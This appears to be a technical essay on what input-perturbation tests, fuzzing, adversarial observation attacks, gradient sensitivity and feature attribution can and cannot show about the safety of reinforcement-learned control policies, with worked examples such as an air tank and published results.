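# Input-perturbation tests, gradient sensitivity and feature attribution as evidence for the safety of a learned control policy

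## What must be true of a learned controller for it to be safe?

A controller reads measurements from a machine and sets the machine's actuators. Thermostats, autopilots and the units that switch a factory's air compressors on and off are all controllers. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a learned controller, a training procedure produces the rule, usually as a neural network, which is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers call the resulting function a policy. It takes the controller's observations and returns an action, so "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing here.

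Engineers can learn little about a policy by reading its weights, so those who want to justify using one commonly test it in three other ways. They change the inputs and observe the output, compute how sensitive the output is to each input, and attribute a share of the output to each input. Engineers have applied combinations of these methods to factory equipment and in aerospace. Whether the results are evidence of safety depends on what safety means for a controller, and much of what makes a controller safe lies outside the network.

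### How training produces a policy

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the standard account in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. At each step, the policy receives the current state, a list of numbers such as pressures or speeds, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

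For example, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) train a policy to drive a small delivery vehicle to a goal past an obstacle and several zones that could harm its cargo. The state is 48 range-sensor readings, and the action is two wheel speeds. The reward grows as the vehicle gets closer to the goal, with 0.1 subtracted for each step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

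This training penalizes collisions but does not forbid them, so a policy can earn a high average return while still crashing occasionally. The engineers must express everything they care about in a single number, the reward, and anything they leave out has no influence on the policy. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that scores well by always driving in reverse, which might endanger its cargo.

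Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and early trials go badly, so engineers normally train in a simulator. The policy then inherits the simulator's errors. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, describes this problem for airflow around fast aircraft, which a numerical solver simulates. If a consistent error in the solver makes an action appear to earn more reward than it would in reality, training will reinforce that action. A policy trained on a coarse solver may end up tuned to blurred shock waves that do not occur in real air. Real hardware also has sensor noise, delays and actuator limits that the simulator may have lacked. Engineers call these differences the simulation-to-reality gap.

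### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system that the policy controls. It includes the tank, vehicle or aircraft, as well as the actuators, the sensors and the delays between them. When the policy and plant run together, they form a closed loop in which the policy's action changes the plant, and the plant's new state becomes the policy's next input.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop as

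x(t+1) = x(t) + [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε]·δ

Here x is the state, u is the policy, ε is an outside disturbance and δ is the length of the time step. F describes how the plant would move if left alone, and B describes how the commands act on it. The plant's motion depends on all of these terms, so the same policy produces a different trajectory if F or B changes.

Feedback also lets one error affect later decisions. A controller that issues a poor command must then deal with the state that command produced, whereas a photo-sorting network's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) notes that even a small input disturbance can cause a comparatively large change in a network's output, and that such disturbances can accumulate in a feedback loop.

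An open-loop check leaves all of this out, because it feeds chosen inputs to the policy and reads the output without running the plant. Such checks are quick and repeatable, and they put no machine at risk. Mathematical proofs about the network's inputs and outputs alone have the same limit. *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) notes that these proofs cannot establish facts about the closed loop, because they do not represent the plant's nonlinear dynamics.

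### Safety as a property of trajectories

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property over trajectories, the sequences of states that a closed loop passes through. The property specifies that a certain bad event will not occur. In the paper's aviation example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. This requirement doesn't mention rudder or throttle settings, and it concerns both aircraft, just as a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns pedestrians as well as the car.

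In its general form, a safety property names a set of harmful states and requires that no trajectory from any permitted starting state, under any permitted disturbance, ever enters it. Where engineers cannot expect to guarantee this, they require that the probability of entering the set stay below a stated figure. For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues allow a collision on at most one mission in ten and no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. They assess sequences of steps because they found "safe" hard to define for single pairs of state and action, since nobody knows how states and actions relate before training, which is supposed to discover that relation.

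By contrast, a statement about single outputs, such as "compressor output rises when pressure falls", is not a safety property, although it sounds like one. A little arithmetic shows this.

Suppose an air tank's pressure differs from its target by e bar, and the policy runs the compressors above or below current demand in proportion to this error. One step later, the pressure has moved back by k times the error, so e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t). With k = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.4 bar shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.1. With k = 2.5, the same shortfall becomes an excess of 0.6 bar, then a shortfall of 0.9, then an excess of 1.35. If the tank's limit is 1 bar above target, the pressure exceeds it on the third step. Yet in both cases the policy raises compressor output whenever pressure falls, at every state.

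The same policy can produce both cases. A given surplus of air raises the pressure five times as much in a tank one-fifth the size, so moving the policy from the large tank to the small one changes 0.5 to 2.5 without changing its weights. An open-loop check on the same inputs returns identical results for both installations, even though only one is safe. This sketch ignores the power limits and changing demand of real compressors, but if they were added, a check that leaves out the tank would still miss the effect of its size.

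### Three ways of probing a policy

An input-perturbation test changes one or more of the policy's inputs and records how the action or the whole run changes. Engineers use it to find out what the policy would do if the situation, or the policy's measurements of it, were different.

Gradient sensitivity measures how steeply the controller's action changes when one input changes by a tiny amount, either at one state or on average over many. It identifies the inputs to which the action is most sensitive.

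Feature attribution divides the output at a given state among the controller's inputs, according to how much each contributed relative to some reference. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, uses a rule from game theory to assign these contributions.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied perturbation tests, gradient sensitivity and feature attribution to a policy for a factory's compressed-air system. These methods are usually open-loop checks, which measure how the policy responds to an input but not how its actions then affect the system. Perturbation is the easiest to extend to the closed loop. Jagtap recommends masking a sensor or delaying an actuator in simulation, then observing the flow as well as the policy. Attribution needs more care, because explaining an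 action is different from explaining its consequences. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes, such as the reward it collects, and show that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes.

### Four claims that sound alike

Reports on learned controllers tend to move between four claims as if each carried the next. The air tank shows how much they differ.

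| Claim | For the air tank | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy responds plausibly | Compressor output rises when pressure falls | A range of pressures where output drops instead |
| The policy relies on sensible inputs | Pressure and expected demand drive the output | Output that follows an irrelevant reading |
| The policy tolerates disturbance | A small sensor error barely changes the output | A small error that shuts the compressors off |
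| The closed loop stays safe | Pressure never passes the tank's limit | One run in which it does |

The policy on the small tank uses only pressure and always pushes in the right direction, so its inputs are sensible and its response is plausible. However, it pushes too hard for that tank. A ranking of inputs by importance cannot reveal this, because pressure would rank first however strongly the policy responded.

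Tolerance of disturbance can mean two things. The first is local robustness, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines for a classifier as giving the correct answer for every input within a fixed distance of a given one. A controller has no labelled correct actions, so the nearest equivalent is that its action should hardly change within that distance. A policy that always issues the same bad command meets this standard. The second meaning is that the plant stays out of harmful states for the whole run, even though its sensors err and its load varies. This is a claim about the closed loop, and open-loop evidence of local robustness does not establish it.

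The first three claims are not sufficient for safety, and strictly they are not necessary either. A delivery vehicle that never moves is useless, but it will never hit a fixed obstacle, so it satisfies the collision requirement. Its policy responds to nothing, relies on no input and has a gradient of zero everywhere.

These methods can still give an engineer good reason to stop and investigate, for example if output drops as pressure falls or tracks a reading that has no bearing on the task. Problems arise when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Bezold and colleagues examined SHAP breakdowns of nine single decisions and concluded that these validated the policy's "physical plausibility and operational safety", although they also call for more work on rare and adversarial scenarios before safety-critical use. Nine breakdowns can support the claim of physical plausibility,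 but operational safety is a claim about trajectories.

### The safety case

Industries that run hazardous equipment often have to produce a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online ASEMS guidance, follows a defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because the argument is specific to an application and environment, a case written for the large air tank would not carry over to the small one. Under the guidance, a safety case should at minimum include evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, or that adequate mitigation covers any failure to do so. It should also include evidence that the requirements are valid for the system as built and that each derived requirement traces back to its source.

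*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adapts the idea to machine-learned components. It starts from the whole system's safety requirements and builds an argument for the component in stages. Imrie and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning with six stages, from scoping to deployment, and give the final testing to an independent team whose test plan the developers are not allowed to see.

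Such an argument is hard to write for a black-box policy. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and a large neural network qualifies even when all its weights are known. With a hand-written controller, an engineer can point to the line that shuts a compressor down at 8 bar and test that line. In a trained network, no single part can be tested for the same requirement, because it entered the reward as a penalty and training spread its effect over all the weights. Formal proof is one alternative, though Akinwande and colleagues still regard scale as the central obstacle to proofs about nonlinear closed loops. Otherwise the evidence has to come from probing the policy or running the loop.

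Closed-loop tests can also miss failures, as the delivery vehicle shows. Besides the limits on collisions and unsafe zones, its designers required it to reach the goal with energy to spare on at least 60% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials with random layouts, it did so 60.2% of the time, hit the obstacle in 7.56% of trials and spent an average of 15.94 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. The independent team got similar figures from 500 random trials. It then ran 250 more trials with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, above the limit of 20.

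The drop in success could be chance, because 250 trials leave a standard error of about three percentage points. The rise in exposure is harder to attribute to chance. The vehicle had met all three requirements, as the developers measured them, until someone chose its starting position. Even those earlier passes were weaker than they looked, because the requirement caps the time in unsafe zones on every mission, and an average of 15.94 is compatible with many missions that ran past 20. Imrie and colleagues rejected the policy at this stage and advised revising the training and test plans.

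## What does changing a controller's inputs show?

The independent team that tested the delivery vehicle started it closer to the obstacle and found a weakness that 1,500 earlier trials had not exposed. This was an input-perturbation test on the closed loop. Other such tests range from changing one input by hand to training a second neural network to make the controller fail. A stronger test is more likely to find a fault if one exists, so passing it is better evidence that there is none.

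### What engineers change and what they record

A test can change four parts of the control loop. An observation error gives the policy a wrong reading but does not itself change the plant. For example, a sensor that reads 0.1 bar high does not change the pressure in the tank. A change to the initial state starts the plant in a different state. A change to the action delays or distorts the command that reaches the actuators. A change to the plant, such as a smaller tank or a heavier vehicle, alters its response to the same commands.

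The engineer then records either one action or a whole run. One action is enough to check whether the response is plausible or locally robust, but the engineer needs whole runs to see the effect of a change in the plant or to test a safety property directly.

| Test | What usually changes | What engineers usually record | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed sweep | One observation at a time | One action | The response is plausible along the lines swept |
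| Random noise | All observations, at every step | A whole run | Ordinary sensor noise does little harm |
| Fuzzing | The initial state and surroundings | A whole run | This search found no failure in the time allowed |
| Importance-driven testing | The state put to the policy | One action per state, with the runs computed from a model | The policy is safe if the model is right |
| Gradient-guided attack | All observations, at every step | A whole run | Errors chosen one step at a time do little harm |
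| Learned adversary | All observations, at every step | A whole run | This adversary found no harmful sequence of errors |

An engineer can also change the controller's actions and the plant in any test that records whole runs. For example, the engineer can repeat a noise test with a slower valve or a smaller tank.

### Sweeps by hand

In a sweep, the engineer holds every input but one at a typical value, moves the remaining input across its range and plots the output. For the air tank, a pressure sweep would show a range in which compressor output drops as pressure falls. Sweeps take little effort, and an engineer who knows the plant can interpret the plot quickly.

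Sweeps that vary one input at a time miss faults that depend on a combination of inputs. For example, a policy might shut the compressors off only when pressure is low and demand is high, which is when the factory most needs air. A pressure sweep run at average demand would look normal, and so would a demand sweep run at normal pressure.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof that varying one input at a time is inefficient. To follow the geometry, scale each input to run from −1 to 1, with its typical value at 0. The possible combinations of n inputs then fill a cube of volume 2ⁿ. Every point in a sweep has all its coordinates but one at zero, so it lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball's share of the cube is

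π^(n/2) / (Γ(n/2 + 1) · 2ⁿ)

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. For two inputs the share is 79%, and for three it is 52%. For nine inputs it is 0.6%, and the cube's corners are three times as far from the centre as the ends of the sweeps. For the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings, the share is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, since nine sweeps cover only nine lines inside the ball. However, 0.6% is not the chance of catching a fault, because the plant may never produce the input combinations at many of the cube's corners, and a fault may happen to lie on one of the lines.

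The warning has not changed practice much. In 2016, according to UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong*, Saltelli judged 96% of published sensitivity analyses to be wrong. In a later review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues insist that such an analysis must vary the inputs over their whole range. Neural network policies are nonlinear, and according to the online guide *Sensitivity Analysis*, modellers do not consider varying inputs only locally to be a valid approach for nonlinear models. The guide also states that this approach underestimates the importance of inputs that interact.

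Trying every combination is rarely possible. Ten values for each of nine inputs make a billion combinations, so engineers sample.

### Random samples and random noise

Suppose a policy misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 states in the population from which an engineer samples. Each random sample misses the fault with probability 0.9999, so 800 samples all miss it with probability 0.9999⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.92. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, the engineer needs about 30,000 samples, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 800 samples show no misbehavior, the engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 1 state in 270.

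If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 sampled states, a policy that acts once a second, and so makes 86,400 decisions a day, would meet it about nine times a day if the plant visited states in the proportions the engineer sampled. Real plants don't, because feedback steers them towards some states and away from others. The fault might never come up, or it might occur at every start-up. The estimate therefore applies to operation only to the extent that the sample matches the states the plant actually visits.

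In a noise test, the engineer adds a random error to every reading at every step of a run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with four simulated walking and running robots, including the four-legged Ant, whose policy receives 111 readings, and HalfCheetah, whose policy receives 17. Averaged over 50 runs, Ant's reward per run fell from 5,687 to 5,261, and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 5,486. Comparing just one run with noise to one without can mislead, particularly in a chaotic closed loop, where a tiny change eventually produces a different trajectory.

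Noise of this kind is mild partly because independent errors cancel. If a policy's action responded linearly and equally strongly to all 111 readings, maximum errors in the harmful direction on every reading would shift the action 111 times as far as one such error. Independent errors, spread evenly between the two limits, would typically shift it only about 6 times as far (√(111/3)). A noise test therefore almost never samples anything close to the worst case. It can predict the effect of ordinary sensor noise, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a shared power supply drifts and biases dozens of sensors at once.

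### Searching for failures

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program generates many unusual inputs to try to crash another program. For a learned controller, a fuzzer generates initial states and surroundings, runs the closed loop from each, and often uses the results to choose what to try next.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compares five fuzzers with plain random testing. The researchers ran each method for 12 hours on each of three tasks and repeated every experiment five times. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. CARLA is a detailed driving simulator in which each test uses 66 numbers to specify the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. The researchers deliberately chose policies with low failure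 rates, which in 1,000 random tests were 1.1% for MountainCar, 1.6% for BipedalWalker and 7.2% for CARLA. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes that each method found.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
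| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spent no time choosing runs. It completed about 445,000 BipedalWalker runs in 12 hours, compared with 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz. The CARLA simulator is slow, so every method completed only about 2,000 runs there, and choosing them well mattered more. About 15% of MDPFuzz's runs ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of the random ones. The CARLA ranking is uncertain, though, because MDPFuzz's crash count had a standard deviation of 55% of its mean over the five repetitions.

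In these figures, "crash" includes a car that fails to climb out of the valley within 200 steps, even though this harms nobody. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same run, so that impossible tasks would not count against the policy under test. This rule also excludes any failure that both policies share.

The number of crashes doesn't reliably indicate the number of faults. The researchers counted two crashes as distinct if they differed in starting point or trajectory, so thousands could have one cause. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's fell into two groups, random testing's into about six and G-Model's into about ten. The starting points that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so one fuzzer may find many crashes even when another finds none.

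A pass is even harder to interpret after a policy has been repaired. On BipedalWalker, the researchers retrained the policy separately on the crashes from each method, then ran all six methods again. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, improved the policy against every method. An engineer who fixes the failures from one search and repeats only that search may well see an improvement even if the policy has become worse overall.

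### Testing where the decision matters

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) argues that fuzz tests which find no failure give no assurance of safety, because they lack a proper measure of coverage. It proposes importance-driven testing instead, which starts from a model of the plant that lists its possible states and the probability of moving between them under each action.

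A program uses this model to compute two probabilities of staying safe from each state. The optimistic one assumes that the policy takes the best possible action in every state where its action hasn't been checked, and the pessimistic one assumes that it takes the worst. The program then ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters there, runs the policy on the top-ranked ones, fixes the resulting actions in the model and recomputes both probabilities. If the pessimistic probability for a state meets the safety requirement, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the unchecked states. If even the optimistic probability falls short, the policy is unsafe from that state.

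In a small grid with slippery tiles around a pool of lava, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random meant querying almost all of them. Fewer queries can be enough because in most states no single action leads to the lava. The earlier calculation that finding a rare fault takes 30,000 samples applies to blind sampling, but with a model of the plant, engineers can look where a fault would do damage.

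Pranger and colleagues also tested, in a model with 25,517 states and five levels of wind disturbance, drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. At the two highest levels, they found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe although a safe course existed. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This made testing feasible but removed the guarantee, because an untested state can differ from the tested states in its group.

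The proof also depends on the model being accurate. If an engineer models the large air tank and installs the policy on the small one, the method will certify a controller that breaks the pressure limit. The 2026 comparison included only fuzzers and random testing, so it doesn't show how this approach would have performed on the same tasks.

### Errors chosen with the gradient

Engineers can also search for harmful errors in the observations. A gradient-guided attack chooses errors within a fixed bound at each step, using the gradient of the policy or of a learned estimate of future reward. One attack that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison changed the action at each step as much as possible. It cut Ant's reward to 1,759 and HalfCheetah's to 1,836, with errors no larger than those in the noise test.

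Another such attack left the HalfCheetah policy with a score of 5,761, higher than its score under random noise. A high score under attack can therefore mean that the policy is robust or that the attack is weak. An attack can be weak because some networks have gradients that mislead its search, a problem called gradient masking.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a further limitation, myopia. An attack that treats each step separately will keep the policy from its best action at that step, but it may miss a sequence of individually harmless-looking errors that leads the plant into a trap several steps later.

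The air tank shows how large the difference can be. Take a tank a little over a quarter the size of the large one, so that k, the strength of the correction, is 1.8. Undisturbed, a shortfall of 0.4 bar becomes an excess of 0.32, then a shortfall of 0.26, and the pressure settles. Now let the pressure sensor be wrong by up to 0.15 bar. With d as the sensor's error, the deviation from target follows

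e(t+1) = −0.8·e(t) − 1.8·d(t)

If the pressure starts on target, one wrong reading moves it by at most 0.27 bar. Random errors, spread evenly between the limits, produce a typical deviation of 0.26 bar. But if the errors change sign in time with the tank's overshoots, each adds to the effect of the last. The deviation then grows from 0.27 to 0.49 to 0.66 bar, and passes the tank's 1-bar limit on the seventh step. In the large tank, where k is 0.5, errors from the same sensor can never move the pressure more than 0.15 bar off target if it starts on target.

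### Learned adversaries

To find the worst sequence of errors, researchers model the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step, the plant is in a true state s, and an adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within 0.15 of the true ones. The policy chooses an action based on ŝ, but the plant's next state depends on s and that action, because the error changes only what the policy observes.

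Now hold the policy fixed. To the adversary, the policy and the plant together are one system to be steered. Its state is s, the adversary's action is the choice of ŝ, and the next state s′ follows with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it receives ŝ, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action takes the plant from s to s′. The adversary's reward at each step is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. With a state, an action, a transition rule and a reward, this is an ordinary control problem. Its solution is the worst adversary for that policy. Under mild conditions a solution exists, and we can search for it with the algorithms used to train controllers.

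The exact solution would give the lowest average return that any errors within the bound could cause. Zhang and colleagues approximated it by training neural networks as adversaries, between 100 and 200 for each policy, and reported the most damaging one. The result proves that the policy can do at least this badly, but a better adversary might do more damage. Later in 2021, Sun and colleagues introduced an adversary that learns faster but needs access to the policy's internals, which a developer has. The table shows average rewards for the same policies under the same error bounds.

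| Robot | No error | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack brought the robot almost to a halt, which left a small positive reward. The learned adversaries made the robot move in the opposite direction, which produced the large negative rewards. Ant kept 93% of its reward in the earlier noise test, where the errors had the same maximum size.

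Irregularities in the neural network explain only part of this weakness. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid with a target and several traps, and computed the best action for every square exactly, without a neural network. The resulting policy reaches the target when there is no interference. When an adversary can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the policy repeatedly enters a trap and never reaches the target. It is vulnerable because it passes close to traps, which is optimal when observations are correct because keeping a distance then has no benefit. A policy that also uses past observations almost eliminates the adversary's effect.

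Developers can train for local robustness by penalizing changes in the action when the readings shift slightly, but this may not remove such a weakness. On Hopper, no penalty strength matched the robustness that Zhang and colleagues got by training the policy against a learned adversary, and the heaviest penalty cut the reward without disturbances to 1,436.

A policy that does well against one learned adversary can also fail against a better one. Against the first learned adversary, an Ant policy trained for local robustness earned a reward of 2,511, and one also trained against such an adversary earned 3,765. Against the adversary of Sun and colleagues, the same two policies scored −1,296 and 220. Retraining against the newer adversary raised the score under the strongest attack to 2,986. The HalfCheetah row shows that a newer adversary is not always stronger, so a careful test uses several.

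The most extreme example is the video game Pong, where the tests changed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0002. Random noise left a policy at its perfect score of 21. The older kind of learned adversary, trained for as long as the newer one, reduced the score only to 20. The newer one reduced it to −21, the lowest possible. The older adversary had failed to learn an effective attack, so anyone who had run only the first two tests would have reported an almost perfectly robust policy.

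These experiments all measure reward rather than safety. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of controllers that respected their safety limits in ordinary tests but broke them under observation attacks, even without losing reward. For a safety case, engineers should therefore make the adversary aim for harmful states and record how often the plant enters them.

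### Robust to what?

Most work on hardening policies limits the size of the error in each reading. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari game policies against other kinds of change, such as making the picture a little brighter, rotating it slightly, blurring it, or shifting it by a pixel or two. None of these changes uses knowledge of the policy. In the game BankHeist, shifting the picture by one pixel in each direction reduced an ordinary policy's score by 98.5%.

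Training against small pixel errors did not generally help, and sometimes made things worse. Over a range of brightness settings, the policy trained this way (the "hardened" policy) failed completely, while the ordinary policy's performance hardly fell. Korkmaz argues that worst-case pixel errors mostly add fine detail to a picture, and that training against them leaves a policy exposed to other kinds of change, such as brightness. The evidence is mixed in places. When the settings were fixed in advance, most of the changes ruined the performance of ordinary and hardened policies alike, and one hardened policy lost almost no performance under a blur that reduced the ordinary policy's by 98%.

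Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, also found that training against observation errors gave little protection against changes to the initial state. Their policies controlled two cooks in a simulated kitchen, and the test placed up to three extra items, such as an onion or a dish, on the counters or in the pots before the run. On one layout, random placements cut an ordinary policy's score from 550 to 24. A policy trained to resist small observation errors scored 304 in the normal kitchen and 40 in the altered one. Training from varied starting arrangements raised those scores to 540 and 243.

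In these kitchens, random changes were enough to ruin a policy, whereas random noise had barely affected Ant. The kind of change can matter as much as how cleverly the tester chooses it. So before testing, engineers need to list what can go wrong at their plant. For example, a loose camera mount can rotate the picture, a dirty lens can blur it, and a forklift driver can leave a pallet where there was none in training. A bound on the error in each sensor reading may not cover any of these changes.

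## What does a controller's gradient show?

Gradient-guided attacks use a policy's gradient to choose harmful input errors. Engineers also examine the gradient itself to measure how strongly the action depends on each input. Software can calculate it at any chosen state in a fraction of a second, but using the result to support claims about other states, larger input changes or the closed loop is much harder.

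### How engineers compute it

A policy with several inputs and several actions has one partial derivative for each input-action pair. The derivative ∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ is the rate at which action i changes as input j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. These derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, J. For the delivery vehicle, 48 range readings and two wheel speeds give 96 entries. If a policy samples its actions from a distribution, engineers can differentiate the mean action, as *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) does.

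To get one score per input, Bezold and colleagues take the absolute value of the derivative at a state s, then average it over N states:

gⱼ(s) = |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|

Gⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ gⱼ(sᵢ)

The analysis used 800 random states. The formulas treat the action as a single number, so if there are several compressors, an engineer must decide whether to score each command separately or differentiate their sum. The sum hides the effect of any input that shifts load from one compressor to another, because the two changes cancel.

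Software finds the derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of the network's arithmetic. Consider a tiny policy with two inputs:

h = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 1), a = 0.5·h

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. At x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, the sum inside it is 0.4, so h = 0.4 and a = 0.2. The software stores these values and works backwards from the output, multiplying the rates of change: 0.5 for the last step, 1 for the ReLU, then 3 for x₁ or 1 for x₂. The gradients are therefore 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. If x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ stays the same, the sum is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and both gradients are 0.

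One backward pass computes the derivative of a controller output with respect to every input. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, computing all the derivatives takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the original function.

A ReLU has no slope at exactly 0, so the software assigns one by convention. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that this can produce a wrong gradient. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but at x = 0 PyTorch returns a slope of 2 instead of 1. They also prove that networks with this defect are vanishingly rare, so misreading a correct gradient is a greater risk for engineers than getting a wrong one.

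### The gradient as a local gain

Control engineers call the amount of action per unit of measurement a gain. Suppose a hand-written controller for the air tank produces 5 units of extra air for each bar of shortfall. Its gain is 5 at every pressure, and its gradient with respect to pressure is −5, because output rises as pressure falls. A neural network's gain varies from state to state, and the gradient gives the gain at one of them. For a small change δ in the inputs,

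π(s + δ) ≈ π(s) + J(s)·δ

If the policy is smooth near s, the approximation improves as δ shrinks. A gradient alone therefore shows only the policy's first-order response to an infinitesimal change from s.

The gradient can establish more when combined with a model of the plant. In the air tank example, errors die away only if k lies between 0 and 2, where k is the policy's gain multiplied by the pressure rise that one unit of air causes. A gain of 5 gives the earlier k values of 0.5 for the large tank, where one unit raises the pressure by 0.1 bar, and 2.5 for the small tank, where one unit raises it by 0.5 bar.

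The same test works for larger systems. Suppose that, near a steady state, the plant's next state is A·x + B·u and the policy observes all of x. Each step then multiplies a small error by approximately the matrix A + B·J, where J is the policy's gradient at the steady state. Small errors die away if all the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors, are smaller than 1 in size. A mean absolute gradient over random states can't replace J in this calculation, which depends on the gradient's signs and its values at the steady state.

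### A ramp and two switches

Three simple policies show how much an average can leave out. Each has one input, x, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ramp outputs x. The steep switch outputs 0 until x = 0.5, rises along a smooth S-curve to 1 at x = 0.5001, and stays there. The exact switch jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5.

| Policy | Total change in output | True mean absolute gradient | Largest gradient | Mean from 800 random samples |
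|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steep switch | 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 0 in 92% of tests, about 13 on average in the rest |
| Exact switch | 1 | 0 | 0, except at the jump, where none exists | 0 |

(The S-curve is 3t² − 2t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across the narrow band.)

The ramp and the steep switch have the same mean slope because the mean slope of a rising function over an interval depends only on its total rise, not on where the rise occurs. So even a perfectly measured mean can't distinguish a compressor that adjusts smoothly from one that goes from idle to full power when its input moves by a ten-thousandth of its range. The exact switch scores 0 because it is flat everywhere except at the jump, and a random sample has no chance of landing on that single point. A ranking by this score would therefore put the input that turns the machine on and off last.

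Estimating the mean from a finite sample adds further error. The steep band covers 1 in 10,000 inputs, so it is as easy to miss as the rare fault in the earlier sampling calculation. If one sample lands there, the estimate will usually be far too high. An engineer would need roughly a million samples to get within about 10% of the true mean.

The score can also exaggerate an input's importance. If the output oscillates between −0.01 and 0.01 a hundred times as x goes from 0 to 1, the mean absolute gradient is 4, although the output never changes by more than 0.02.

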